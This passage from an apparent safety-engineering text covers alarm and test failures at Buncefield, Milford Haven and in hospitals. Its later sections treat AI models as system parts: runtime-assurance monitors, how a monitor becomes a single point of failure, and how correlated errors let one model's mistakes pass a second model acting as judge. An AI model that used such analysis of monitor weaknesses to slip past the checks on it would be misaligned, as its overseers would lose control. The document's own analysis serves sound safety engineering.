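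### Buncefield: the test that disabled the switch

Because the gauge was so unreliable, the independent switch mattered a great deal. Motherwell had installed it fairly recently, in July 2004. A floating lid lay on the petrol, and if the lid rose high enough, it lifted a weight hanging from the switch. This raised a magnet, which operated the electrical contact.

To test the switch without overfilling the tank, a technician used a lever on the outside that moved the magnet directly. The lever had three positions:

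- Horizontal was the normal operating position.
- Raising the lever lifted the magnet, as a high level would, and set off the alarm.
- Lowering it tested the same model of switch when a site used it to detect a *low* level. On a switch meant to detect a high level, the lowered lever kept the alarm from working.

A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. On an earlier version of the switch, a slot held the lever, and the padlock was just a precaution against tampering. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, later removed the slot. Only the padlock then stopped the lever from dropping under its own weight, but TAV did not make this clear to its customers. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was still there to deter tampering and left it off.

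After each periodic test, the technicians therefore left the lever either lowered or free to fall into that position. The next test could not reveal the problem because the technician raised the lever to carry it out, the magnet moved to the contact, and the alarm sounded as it should. Then the technician let go of the lever. A site could have tested this switch every day and passed every test, yet had no protection between tests.

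The design also added this risk for no benefit, since Tank 912 needed no low-level detection and so had no use for the lowered position. After the explosion, TAV fitted a pin that stops the lever from going below the horizontal. A review of how the lever could fail, or of what would happen without the padlock, could have led to the same pin years earlier. None of the depot operator's staff knew why the padlock mattered. The Competent Authority also found that TAV should have warned its customers, that Motherwell should have understood what it was installing, and that the operator should have supervised the work on such important equipment.

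Even known faults went unrepaired for months at the depot. By early April 2004, staff knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 did not work, but they kept using the tank for almost three months before Motherwell fitted a new one. Another busy petrol tank ran without a working switch for at least nine months. The formula $\lambda T/2$ assumes that a fault is repaired as soon as a test finds it. Three months without protection raise the average probability of failure on demand for that year to about 0.25, more than fifty times the 0.0044 for the overfill cut-off with yearly tests.

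The first recommendation in the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) is a systematic assessment of the safety integrity level that each site requires. The next nine concern high-integrity systems to keep fuel inside the tanks. In 2009 the Process Safety Leadership Group set new benchmarks for overfill prevention and automatic shutdown, according to *Buncefield 20 years on*, an article by Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Safety integrity assessments are useful, but one based only on the failure rate of the switch's parts and the test interval would have missed the problem with the lever, and could have given the switch an excellent reliability figure while it was out of action.

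### When testing does harm

A more realistic calculation includes what the test itself does to the equipment. Let $p$ be the chance that a test leaves the function disabled until the next one, and $\tau$ the time for which the function is out of service during each test. If the test finds all other faults, then

$$PFD \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2} + p + \frac{\tau}{T}.$$

Testing more often reduces only the first term. The second stays the same and the third grows. The table applies this to the overfill cut-off, assuming that one test in 1,000 leaves it disabled and that each test takes it out of service for two hours.

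| Test interval | Faults since the last test | Left disabled by the test | Out of service for the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.0119 | 0.0130 |
| Twelve weeks | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |
| One year | 0.0044 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 | 0.0056 |

Weekly tests are worse than yearly ones here and would drop the function to level 1. The best interval is $\sqrt{2\tau/\lambda}$, which is 2,000 hours, or just under twelve weeks. The operator can remove the third term by not filling the tank during a test, and frequent testing then helps again. But the total can never fall below $p$. At Buncefield $p$ was very high because technicians "frequently left" the switches inoperable, so no test interval would have made them reliable.

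Taking equipment apart for a test creates further opportunities for mistakes. In July 1988, technicians on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea removed a pump's pressure relief valve for periodic recertification, though the valve may have been in perfect condition. They did not finish that day, so they closed the open pipe with a metal plate that was probably not tight. The night shift did not know that the valve was missing. When another pump failed, they started this one, and gas most likely escaped around the plate and exploded. The fire killed 167 people.

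A setting changed for a test can be just as dangerous if no one changes it back. Before Helios Airways Flight 522 left Cyprus in August 2005, a ground engineer switched the pressurisation system from automatic to manual to check the cabin for air leaks. The system most likely stayed in manual, and the pilots missed the setting in their own checks. The cabin did not pressurise properly as the aircraft climbed, and the crew lost consciousness. The aircraft flew on autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed near Athens, killing all 121 people on board.

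Tests can also wear equipment out. Emergency diesel generators at nuclear plants have to reach full power within seconds, and American plants used to test this with frequent fast starts from cold. In 1984 the US nuclear regulator encouraged plants to do fewer of these tests because they were damaging the engines. Warming the engine first and starting it more slowly causes less wear, but doesn't show whether the engine can start fast enough in an emergency, so plants still do some fast starts.

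## Turning a detected fault into a warning that someone can act on

Some systems deal with a detected fault on their own, as the Airbus A330 does when one flight control computer takes over from another. Many can only warn a person, so the protection depends on that person responding correctly in time.

### From the alert to the recovery

A warning prevents harm only if the system issues it and someone notices it, understands it, believes it and acts on it in time.

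| Stage | Typical problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | The warning is disabled or has no power | The sensor disagreement message on most 737 MAX aircraft |
| Noticed | Hundreds of other alarms hide it | The Milford Haven refinery in 1994 |
| Understood | It does not explain what is wrong or what to do | "Malfunction 54" on the Therac-25 |
| Believed | Too many earlier alarms were false | Heart monitors on hospital wards |
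| Acted on in time | It comes too late | Early ground proximity warnings near steep terrain |

Suppose a system issues a warning for 99 percent of faults. People notice 95 percent of those warnings and understand 95 percent of the ones they notice. They believe 90 percent of the ones they understand, and act in time on 90 percent of the ones they believe. Multiplying the five figures shows that people act in time on 72 percent of faults, so more than a quarter still cause harm. A perfect detector would raise the 72 percent only to 73 percent.

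Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which inspects chemical plants, lets a company credit an ordinary safety alarm with at most a tenfold reduction in risk (*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*). To claim more, the company has to manage the whole chain, including the operator's response, to the standard for automatic safety systems. The chain in the example reduces the risk by a factor of less than four.

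For airliners, 14 CFR 25.1309(c) requires manufacturers to give crews the information they need to correct an unsafe condition in time. The FAA counts a condition as unsafe if it would contribute significantly to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome unless the crew noticed and corrected it. Any indication should be "timely, obvious, clear, and unambiguous". If the crew must act immediately, the warning should get their attention and come while they and the aircraft can still prevent a catastrophe. The aircraft's behaviour, such as buffeting before a stall, can serve as the warning. Manufacturers also have to assess nuisance alerts and treat the loss of a warning as a separate failure condition.

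Crews may need to know about a fault that has no noticeable effect yet. They may have to land early, for example, if another failure would now be much more serious. But the FAA allows designers to suppress an alert during take-off or another critical phase if responding to it would be more dangerous than not knowing about the fault.

The time people need to respond also determines where to set an alarm. Suppose the level in a tank rises by 2 centimetres a minute. An operator may take 3 minutes to notice the alarm, 5 to find the cause and 2 to send a command, and the valve then takes 5 minutes to close. The level rises 30 centimetres in those 15 minutes, so the alarm must go off at least that far below the overflow point. A lower setting leaves more time, but routine filling reaches it more often and sets off alarms that need no response.

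### Why a good monitor can give mostly false alarms

When a fault is rare, even an accurate monitor can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 10,000 checks. The monitor detects 99 percent of faults, and it gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the checks on a healthy system. In a million checks:

- The fault is present in 100, which produce 99 real alarms.
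- The system is healthy in 999,900, which produce 9,999 false alarms.

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100. As a formula,

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0098.$$

Detecting every fault would hardly change this, because the false alarms would remain. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would make about half of the alarms real. Many self-tests run a second check before raising an alarm, which could achieve that reduction if false results occur independently, but the monitor would then miss about 2 percent of faults instead of 1 percent.

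It can still make sense to respond when 99 of 100 alarms are false. Let $p$ be the chance that an alarm is real, $c$ the cost of responding and $L$ the harm that a response to a real alarm prevents. Responding is worthwhile on average if

$$pL > c.$$

If the probability that an alarm is real is $p = 0.01$, people should respond to every alarm when the harm would be 1,000 times as great as the burden of responding, but not when it would be only 50 times as great.

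In practice, people rely largely on experience to decide whether to respond to an alarm. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted students with alarms while they worked on a task. The alarms were real 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time, depending on the group. About 90 percent of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be real. Someone who responded to the monitor above in this way would ignore 99 of every 100 real alarms. However, the experiment did not test alarms that unreliable, and a plant operator can often check other instruments before deciding.

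People can also trust a monitor too much and assume that all is well when it gives no warning. The supervisors at Buncefield relied on three alarms that a single stuck gauge had disabled, and people who rely on AI advice can make a similar mistake.

### Ground proximity warnings

In a *controlled flight into terrain*, a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground or water without realising the danger. In December 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice their slow descent into the Florida Everglades. AOPA's *CFIT Avoidance Strategies* calls this crash the main justification for a US rule that required ground proximity warning systems on airliners from December 1975.

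The system uses a radio altimeter, which measures the height above the ground directly below. A computer sounds a warning if, for instance, the aircraft is descending too fast for its height or the ground is rising quickly towards it. The first units gained a reputation for false alarms. Wiener adds that crews were often unsure which condition had set off the alert.

*The performance of warning systems in avoiding controlled-flight-into-terrain (CFIT) accidents* (1982) used accident data and pilots' incident reports to assess this system and a similar one for air traffic controllers. It concluded that the two had "dramatically reduced accidents", and attributed this partly to well-chosen triggering conditions and partly to the alarms' persistence. False and nuisance alarms continued, but there was no evidence that they had caused an accident.

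It probably also helped that a pilot who climbs after a false alarm loses only a few minutes, while one who ignores a real alarm may have only seconds to live. Airlines therefore train crews to climb at once and look for the cause afterwards, unless they can clearly see that they are safe. This lets crews act before they understand the warning or even fully believe it.

The original system could not look ahead, so pilots approaching a steep mountainside could have too little time to respond. In the 1990s manufacturers introduced an enhanced version that compares the aircraft's position with a database of terrain and obstacles. Almost 99 percent of flights now have some form of terrain warning, according to Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety*.

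The rate of these accidents fell by a factor of seven between 1997 and 2017, according to an Airbus analysis that the Flight Safety Foundation reports. Warnings account for only part of the fall, because cockpit displays also made navigation more accurate over the same period. From 2008 to 2017, 42 fatal accidents of this kind still killed 892 people. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, recorded one in 2025 in the Commonwealth of Independent States that killed 48.

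### Milford Haven: 275 alarms in 11 minutes

On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and disturbed several of its processing units. Over the next five hours, the operators tried to stabilise the plant while alarms sounded in rapid succession. The outlet valve on one vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open, and the operators kept pumping flammable liquid into the vessel. The liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the pipes leading to the flare, which were not designed to carry it. One pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons leaked out and exploded, injuring 26 people.

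In the last 11 minutes, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. They could not pick out the important ones by priority, because 87 percent of the plant's alarms were high priority. The screens also gave them no overview. A simple comparison of how much liquid was entering and leaving each part of the plant could have shown them that the vessel was filling up.

Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* describes an Esso plant where operators had at least 300 or 400 alarms on an ordinary day. Investigators of one incident counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift, about 12 a minute.

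After Milford Haven, the Health and Safety Executive published a review of how chemical and power companies managed alarms. In 1999 EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, issued a guide called EEMUA 191. It is now in its fourth edition, according to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024). The guide and later international standards recommend similar limits, which the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises:

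| Measure | Target for one operator's console |
|---|---|
| Average rate | About one alarm in 10 minutes |
| Highest number in any 10 minutes | 10 |
| Time in a *flood*, with more alarms than the operator can manage | Less than 1 percent |
| Priorities of the alarms that sound | About 80 percent low, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high |

The limit on the average alarm rate allows an operator about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond before the next alarm. At Milford Haven, the final alarm rate was 25 times the limit for a ten-minute peak. These limits are rules of thumb for large plants with a central control room, and other sites may need different ones.

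Companies often start with the few alarms that cause most of the nuisance alerts. For example, if a level hovers around the alarm point of 80 percent, the alarm may switch on and off every few seconds. Engineers can stop this by letting the alarm clear only when the level falls below 78 percent. Operators can also "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time so that it returns even if they forget to switch it back on.

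In a more thorough review, reviewers ask what each alarm is for. In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, the Health and Safety Executive states that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time for it. A message that a pump has started normally can go in a log instead. Reviewers have to be careful, because deleting a useful alarm also lowers the average alarm rate. The average can also mislead because it includes periods when the plant is running smoothly and operators hardly need alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre notes that most alarm systems fail during an upset, when they would be most useful.

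### Alerts in hospitals

Hospital computers warn doctors who order an unusual dose or a drug that might interact with another. Doctors override most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46 to 96 percent.

An override can be the right decision. The patient may have taken both drugs safely for years, or the doctor may already plan to monitor the side effect. Across studies, reviewers judged between 29 and 100 percent of overrides appropriate. In *Prospective Evaluation of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Over-rides in the Intensive Care Unit* (2018), Wong and colleagues judged 82 percent of 2,448 overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from the drug followed 16.5 percent of the inappropriate overrides and 2.7 percent of the appropriate ones.

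Bedside monitors have a similar problem. They sound an alarm if, for instance, a patient's heart rate or oxygen level leaves a set range. In a 2016 review of studies from different hospital settings, Paine and colleagues found that the share of monitor alarms that called for any action ranged from less than 1 percent to 36 percent. Many of the rest were false alarms, caused for example by a sensor slipping off a finger. Others were correct but pointless because the value returned to normal by itself.

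Alarms that need no action may slow nurses' responses to later alarms. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, analysed 210 hours of video. On the ordinary ward, 99 percent of the alarms about a patient's condition needed no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. Busy periods could explain part of this, since they produce more alarms and leave nurses less time to answer them.

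### Soft and hard limits on infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. A "smart" pump also has a library of drugs with dose limits, and checks the nurse's settings against those limits. If a dose exceeds a *soft limit*, the pump shows a warning that the nurse can override. If it exceeds a *hard limit*, the pump will not run at that setting. The nurse then has to change the dose or switch to the pump's basic mode, which does not check doses.

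Rothschild and colleagues (2005) ran the best-known experiment, *A Controlled Trial of Smart Infusion Pumps*, in the heart-surgery units of a Boston hospital. They turned the pumps' alerts on in some periods and off in others. Serious medication mistakes occurred at a rate of 2.41 per 100 patient-days of pump use with the alerts on and 2.03 with them off, a difference that could easily be chance. Nurses had bypassed the drug library for about a quarter of the infusions and often overrode the alerts. The trial shows that the pumps did not help much as the nurses used them, but it is weaker evidence of how well they would work if nurses always used the library.

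*The Impact of Traditional and Smart Pump Infusion Technology on Nurse Medication Administration Performance in a Simulated Inpatient Unit* (Trbovich and colleagues, 2010), a later simulation study, tested hard and soft limits separately. Twenty-four nurses used different pumps to carry out orders with planted mistakes. When a dose exceeded the hard limit, 75 percent of the nurses corrected it with a smart pump and 38 percent with an ordinary pump. When it exceeded only the soft limit, the type of pump made no significant difference.

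Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, analysed about 370,000 infusion starts in a newborn intensive care unit. Hard upper limits blocked 160 attempts, at doses up to 29 times the maximum. Nurses overrode 79 percent of the warnings about soft upper limits. They cancelled or changed the other 2,093 infusions, which may have prevented some harm.

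Melton and colleagues looked at 20 of the blocked attempts individually and found that 5 may have been deliberate rather than mistakes. Nurses sometimes set a high rate to fill the tubing before treatment, because filling it at the normal rate took up to an hour. In one month, a single patient accounted for three-quarters of the alerts, including all 415 for one painkiller. Adjusting the limits for such a patient, with a doctor's approval, could remove many pointless alerts without affecting anyone else.

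Souza, Mourad and colleagues, who work for the pump maker Baxter, analysed the largest data set in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (2026). It covers 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. On average, there was one alert for every three infusions that used the pump's drug library. Most of these alerts concerned a large change from the current rate. Nurses overrode 98 percent of the rate-change alerts and 93 percent of the soft-limit alerts.

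Souza and colleagues call an alert a "good catch" if the nurse changed the settings afterwards, and hard limits produced 68 percent of the good catches. This comparison favours hard limits, because nobody can override them and the study counts every hard-limit alert as a good catch. The records also don't show whether the original setting would have harmed the patient, or whether the nurse switched to basic mode after the pump rejected it.

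The main weakness of hard limits is that nurses can bypass them by switching to basic mode, which has no dose limits. A nurse with an urgent and unusual case may do this if a limit is too strict. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* (Alamer and Alanazi, 2023) describes a hospital where staff could see immediately when someone programmed an infusion outside the library. Six intensive care units with this monitoring used the library every time, while other departments bypassed it for 34 percent of infusions. The departments may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that bypassing can be avoided.

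Hard limits therefore make most sense for doses that are never right, such as ten times the largest dose any patient needs. Soft limits suit doses that are unusual but sometimes correct, and they work best if they are wide enough that nurses rarely see a warning.

### Making mistakes visible and reversible

An alarm needs a rule for what counts as wrong, but sometimes only the operator knows what they meant to do, so designers also try to let people catch their own mistakes. Wiener uses the term *error-evident* for displays that help with this. For example, a mistyped waypoint can appear as a sharp bend in the route on an aircraft's map, but is easy to miss in a list of codes.

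In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The crew may have meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but selected 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast. The same knob set both values, and the display showed "-3.3" for the angle and "-33" for the descent rate. Airbus later changed the display to show all four digits of the descent rate. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, and Wiener writes that the crash revived the debate over whether to make such systems compulsory.

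A display can also make a mistake hard to notice. In the Atlanta incident report that Wiener reprints, a captain pressed a knob while turning it, and a guidance bar stayed centred because it was now following the wrong mode. The map covered 20 miles, too wide an area to show the aircraft drifting off course. The reporting pilot recommended a different map setting that makes such drift obvious.

Since 2013, a US rule has required cockpit equipment to help crews detect and manage their own mistakes, as far as practicable. Hooey and colleagues work through an example in which controllers send taxi instructions as text. A pilot might overlook an instruction to stop before a certain taxiway. The designers highlight the instruction in the message to make this less likely. They also draw the stopping point on the navigation display, so a pilot who misses the text has another chance to notice in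 time where to stop.

*Read-back* gives another person a chance to notice a mistake. A pilot repeats a clearance, including the runway, and the controller listens for differences. Barenfanger and colleagues (2004), in *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information*, tested the same practice on 822 calls from hospital laboratories. Read-back revealed 29 mistakes, about one in every 28 calls. But Wiener warns that more talk on a crowded radio frequency can itself lead to misunderstandings.

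Equipment can also read a command back before carrying it out. In many electrical control systems, an operator selects a circuit breaker and the equipment reports which one it has selected. The breaker moves only after the operator confirms, and the selection expires if the confirmation takes too long. This catches a click on the wrong symbol, but it doesn't help if the operator is mistaken about which breaker to operate.

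A system with *delayed execution* announces an action and waits before carrying it out. Some fire-extinguishing systems that fill a room with gas sound an alarm about half a minute before releasing it, so people can leave and, in some designs, stop a release that someone triggered by mistake. The delay has to be long enough for someone to notice the mistake, but a real fire keeps growing in the meantime.

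*Undo* needs no delay, but it has to be ready in advance, and it works only if the system can restore the earlier state before the mistake does harm. A pilot can reselect the previous heading, but a nurse who stops an infusion can't remove the drug that has already entered the patient.

During a drill on 13 January 2018, a worker at Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state. The software had asked for confirmation, but the worker believed the attack was real and clicked "yes". Within minutes the agency knew there was no missile, but it had no correction message prepared and took 38 minutes to send one. The agency then began to require a second person to approve alerts, and prepared a cancellation message that it could send at once. These changes avoided adding a long delay before each alert, which would be dangerous in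 a real attack because people might have only minutes to find shelter.

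## Safety functions when a part is a machine-learning model or an AI agent

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as running commands on a computer, to complete a task. To a safety engineer, both are parts that sometimes produce wrong outputs, as sensors and tired operators do. Interlocks, monitors and backups can contain a model's mistakes too, but engineers know less about how often those mistakes will occur and what they will look like.

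### What is different about a learned part

Developers train models to recognise pedestrians in camera images because nobody can write a complete requirement for that task, whereas an engineer can test an overfill switch against a one-line requirement. Aviation engineers usually derive detailed requirements from general ones, but EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, notes that it may be difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully this way. The training data partly specify what the system should do, so a gap in the data acts like a missing requirement.

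The failure rate is also unknown. A valve's rate comes from records of similar valves in similar service. A model fails on particular inputs rather than from wear, so its rate depends on how often those inputs occur and may differ between two cities or two hospitals. Engineers need about 3,000 representative test cases without a wrong output to show with 95 percent confidence that a model is wrong less than once in 1,000 uses. They have to repeat this testing each time they retrain the model.

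A hardware self-test can confirm that the processor works and that the stored model is intact, but it cannot detect a wrong answer that the model gives with high confidence, so its diagnostic coverage for such errors is zero. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. NTSB investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier path each time the classification changed. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car maker's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and the safety driver was looking at a phone.

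A second copy of the model gives the same wrong answer to the same input, so for these mistakes the beta factor is close to 100 percent. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for using AI agents in critical engineering work, notes that identical copies of conventional software raise the same concern in nuclear plants.

### Runtime assurance

Engineers can use a controller they cannot verify if a simpler system that they can verify limits what it does. They call this *runtime assurance*. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. It works as follows:

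1. The unproven controller, for example a neural network, proposes an action.
2. A monitor checks whether the system would stay in its *recovery region*, the set of states from which the backup can still prevent an accident.
3. If so, a switch passes the action on.
4. If not, the switch hands control to the backup, a simple controller that engineers have verified.

The recovery region is smaller than the safe region, as *Certified Control* (2021) explains. Suppose a neural network is taxiing an aircraft towards a line it must not cross, at 10 metres per second. The brakes can slow the aircraft by 2 metres per second every second. The monitor and the brakes together need one second to respond, and in that second the network could still speed the aircraft up to 11 metres per second. The distance the aircraft needs to stop is then

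$$10 \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times 1^2 + \frac{11^2}{2 \times 2} \approx 41 \text{ metres}.$$

The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup at least 41 metres before the line. At 30 metres the aircraft is still in the safe region, but the backup can no longer stop it in time.

The monitor needs only the position, the speed and the strength of the brakes, and does not depend on how the network works. The backup can also be much less capable than the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The idea is older than its use with neural networks. According to *Certified Control*, the Boeing 777 has a secondary controller that uses control laws based on the simpler ones of the 747 and keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits.

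In flight, the backup controller has to do more than stop the vehicle, and a good one may be hard to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, presented a design that does not need this verification. Its monitor checks each proposed command together with a backup manoeuvre that could follow it. If the combination is safe, the aircraft carries out the command and stores the manoeuvre. If not, it flies the manoeuvre it stored one step earlier, which has already passed the check. They tested the design on simulated groups of F-16 fighters controlled by neural networks. The networks occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the aircraft did not collide. A mathematical proof rules out collisions as long as the aircraft behave as the monitor's equations predict.

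The strongest evidence from real flights comes from a system that overrides human pilots. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots in all. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the mission, because pilots would not have tolerated a system that often took over needlessly.

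### Where the monitor becomes the single point of failure

Since nobody knows how often the model is wrong, a cautious designer assumes it can be wrong at any time. Under that assumption, a failure of the monitor alone is enough to cause an accident.

This can happen even if the monitor's hardware and software work perfectly. If the monitor takes the aircraft's position from the same camera as the neural network, glare on the lens can cause errors in both. The monitor's assumptions can also be wrong. On a wet surface that halves the braking, the aircraft in the example needs 71 metres to stop, so a monitor set for 41 metres switches 30 metres too late. A monitor that checks only for the line will not respond to a baggage cart parked in front of it.

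Familiar remedies include a separate sensor, a second monitor and a regular test that forces the switch to operate. Unlike the model, a monitor is usually small enough for engineers to analyse with a fault tree. A larger margin protects against wrong assumptions but makes the backup take over more often.

Runtime assurance also requires engineers to define the danger in measurable terms. They can measure the distance to a line, but they have no such measure for a wrong diagnosis or a misleading summary. Developers often use a second model to monitor such outputs, but it is less useful if both models make the same mistakes.

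### When different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would have produced a match a third of the time. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, the rate across 349 models was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

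Wrong answer keys may explain part of that last result. Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, the question set used in the 71-model comparison, contain an error. If the answer key is wrong and two models both give the true answer, they count as sharing a mistake.

On some questions, almost every model also chooses the same wrong option, much as programs from several teams failed on the same inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, but 15 random guessers would do just as well if each question had four options.

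A model that judges other models accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one, so it is lenient with models that share its mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models because they rejected correct answers that differed from their own.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how much a second model can help. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the chances that each of two models accepts a false claim, and $\rho$ the correlation between their mistakes. Both accept it with probability

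$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models each accept 10 percent of false claims and their mistakes are independent, 1 percent of false claims get past both. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.36, 4.2 percent do. The second model then catches about 58 percent of the first one's mistakes, compared with 90 percent if the mistakes were independent.

Using models from different families is a common attempt at diversity. In tests of 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues found that it lowered the correlation between models' mistakes from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example, that would reduce the 4.2 percent only to 3.3 percent, while halving each model's rate of mistakes instead would reduce it to 2.0 percent. Mixing families also did little to reduce the measured share of false claims that both models accepted. With one method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal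 activity, this share was 9.8 percent for pairs from the same family and 8.9 percent for pairs from different families. With another method, it was slightly higher for pairs from different families. All the models judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues suspect that mistakes may correlate more when one model judges another's writing.

Developers can find some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. For example, they can ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. A model that answers yes to both questions must be wrong about one. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check found between 30 and 78 percent of the shared mistakes in written answers. It cannot find the rest, because a model that answers both questions wrong is still consistent.

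### Models that check their own answers

A model that reviews its own answer is even less independent of the source of the mistake. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 review its answers to school mathematics problems without outside feedback. Its accuracy fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than it corrected.

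Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same mistakes in a model's own earlier output and in a user's message. The 14 models tested had an average "blind spot" of about 64 percent, meaning that they often failed to correct mistakes in their own output that they could correct in the user's message. Adding "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the difference, which suggests that the models had the ability to correct themselves but did not use it. Neither result carries over directly to current models, because developers now train many of them to check their steps before answering.

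A check is more useful if it uses evidence from outside the model. A program can run the code that a model wrote, compare a quoted dose with the drug library, or recalculate a trajectory. In *GURU*, validated solvers and a rules engine check the agents' proposals. Where only a model can do the checking, developers have to measure how often it catches real mistakes and how many false alarms it raises, because if mistakes are rare, most alarms from even a good checker will be false.

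### AI as a second reader of mammograms

European breast screening programmes often have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could replace part of this redundancy. It randomly assigned women either to the usual double reading or to a process in which software first scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist then read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also supported the radiologists' decisions. A radiologist still read every examination, so a score that was too low removed only the second reader.

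The interim analysis covered 80,033 women. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5 percent in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that in a later analysis the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29 percent, with 44 percent less reading work.

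Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so a better test than the number of cancers found is the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between two screenings. There were 12 percent fewer interval cancers with the software. This difference could have been chance, but the trial was designed only to show that the new process was not worse. The new process also detected a larger share of all cancers, by 6.7 percentage points, without more false positives. The trial covered one national programme and one version of one product, and it has not shown whether fewer women die.

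Interval cancers also show how independent the software is of the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested two versions of the software on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found by screening, compared with 87.1 percent for the older one. Both versions gave their highest score to only about 45 percent of interval cancers. The software was therefore much more likely to miss cancers that the radiologists had also missed, partly because some of them were not yet visible. The update mainly improved results on cancers the radiologists could already find.

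Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the readers more independent. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the software's result, and the software could send an examination to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this triple reading did better than the usual process. However, two radiologists still have to read each examination.

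### Doctors' detection rates without AI

A human backup may get worse if people come to rely on the software. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The software marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced the software, the doctors used it for some patients but not others.

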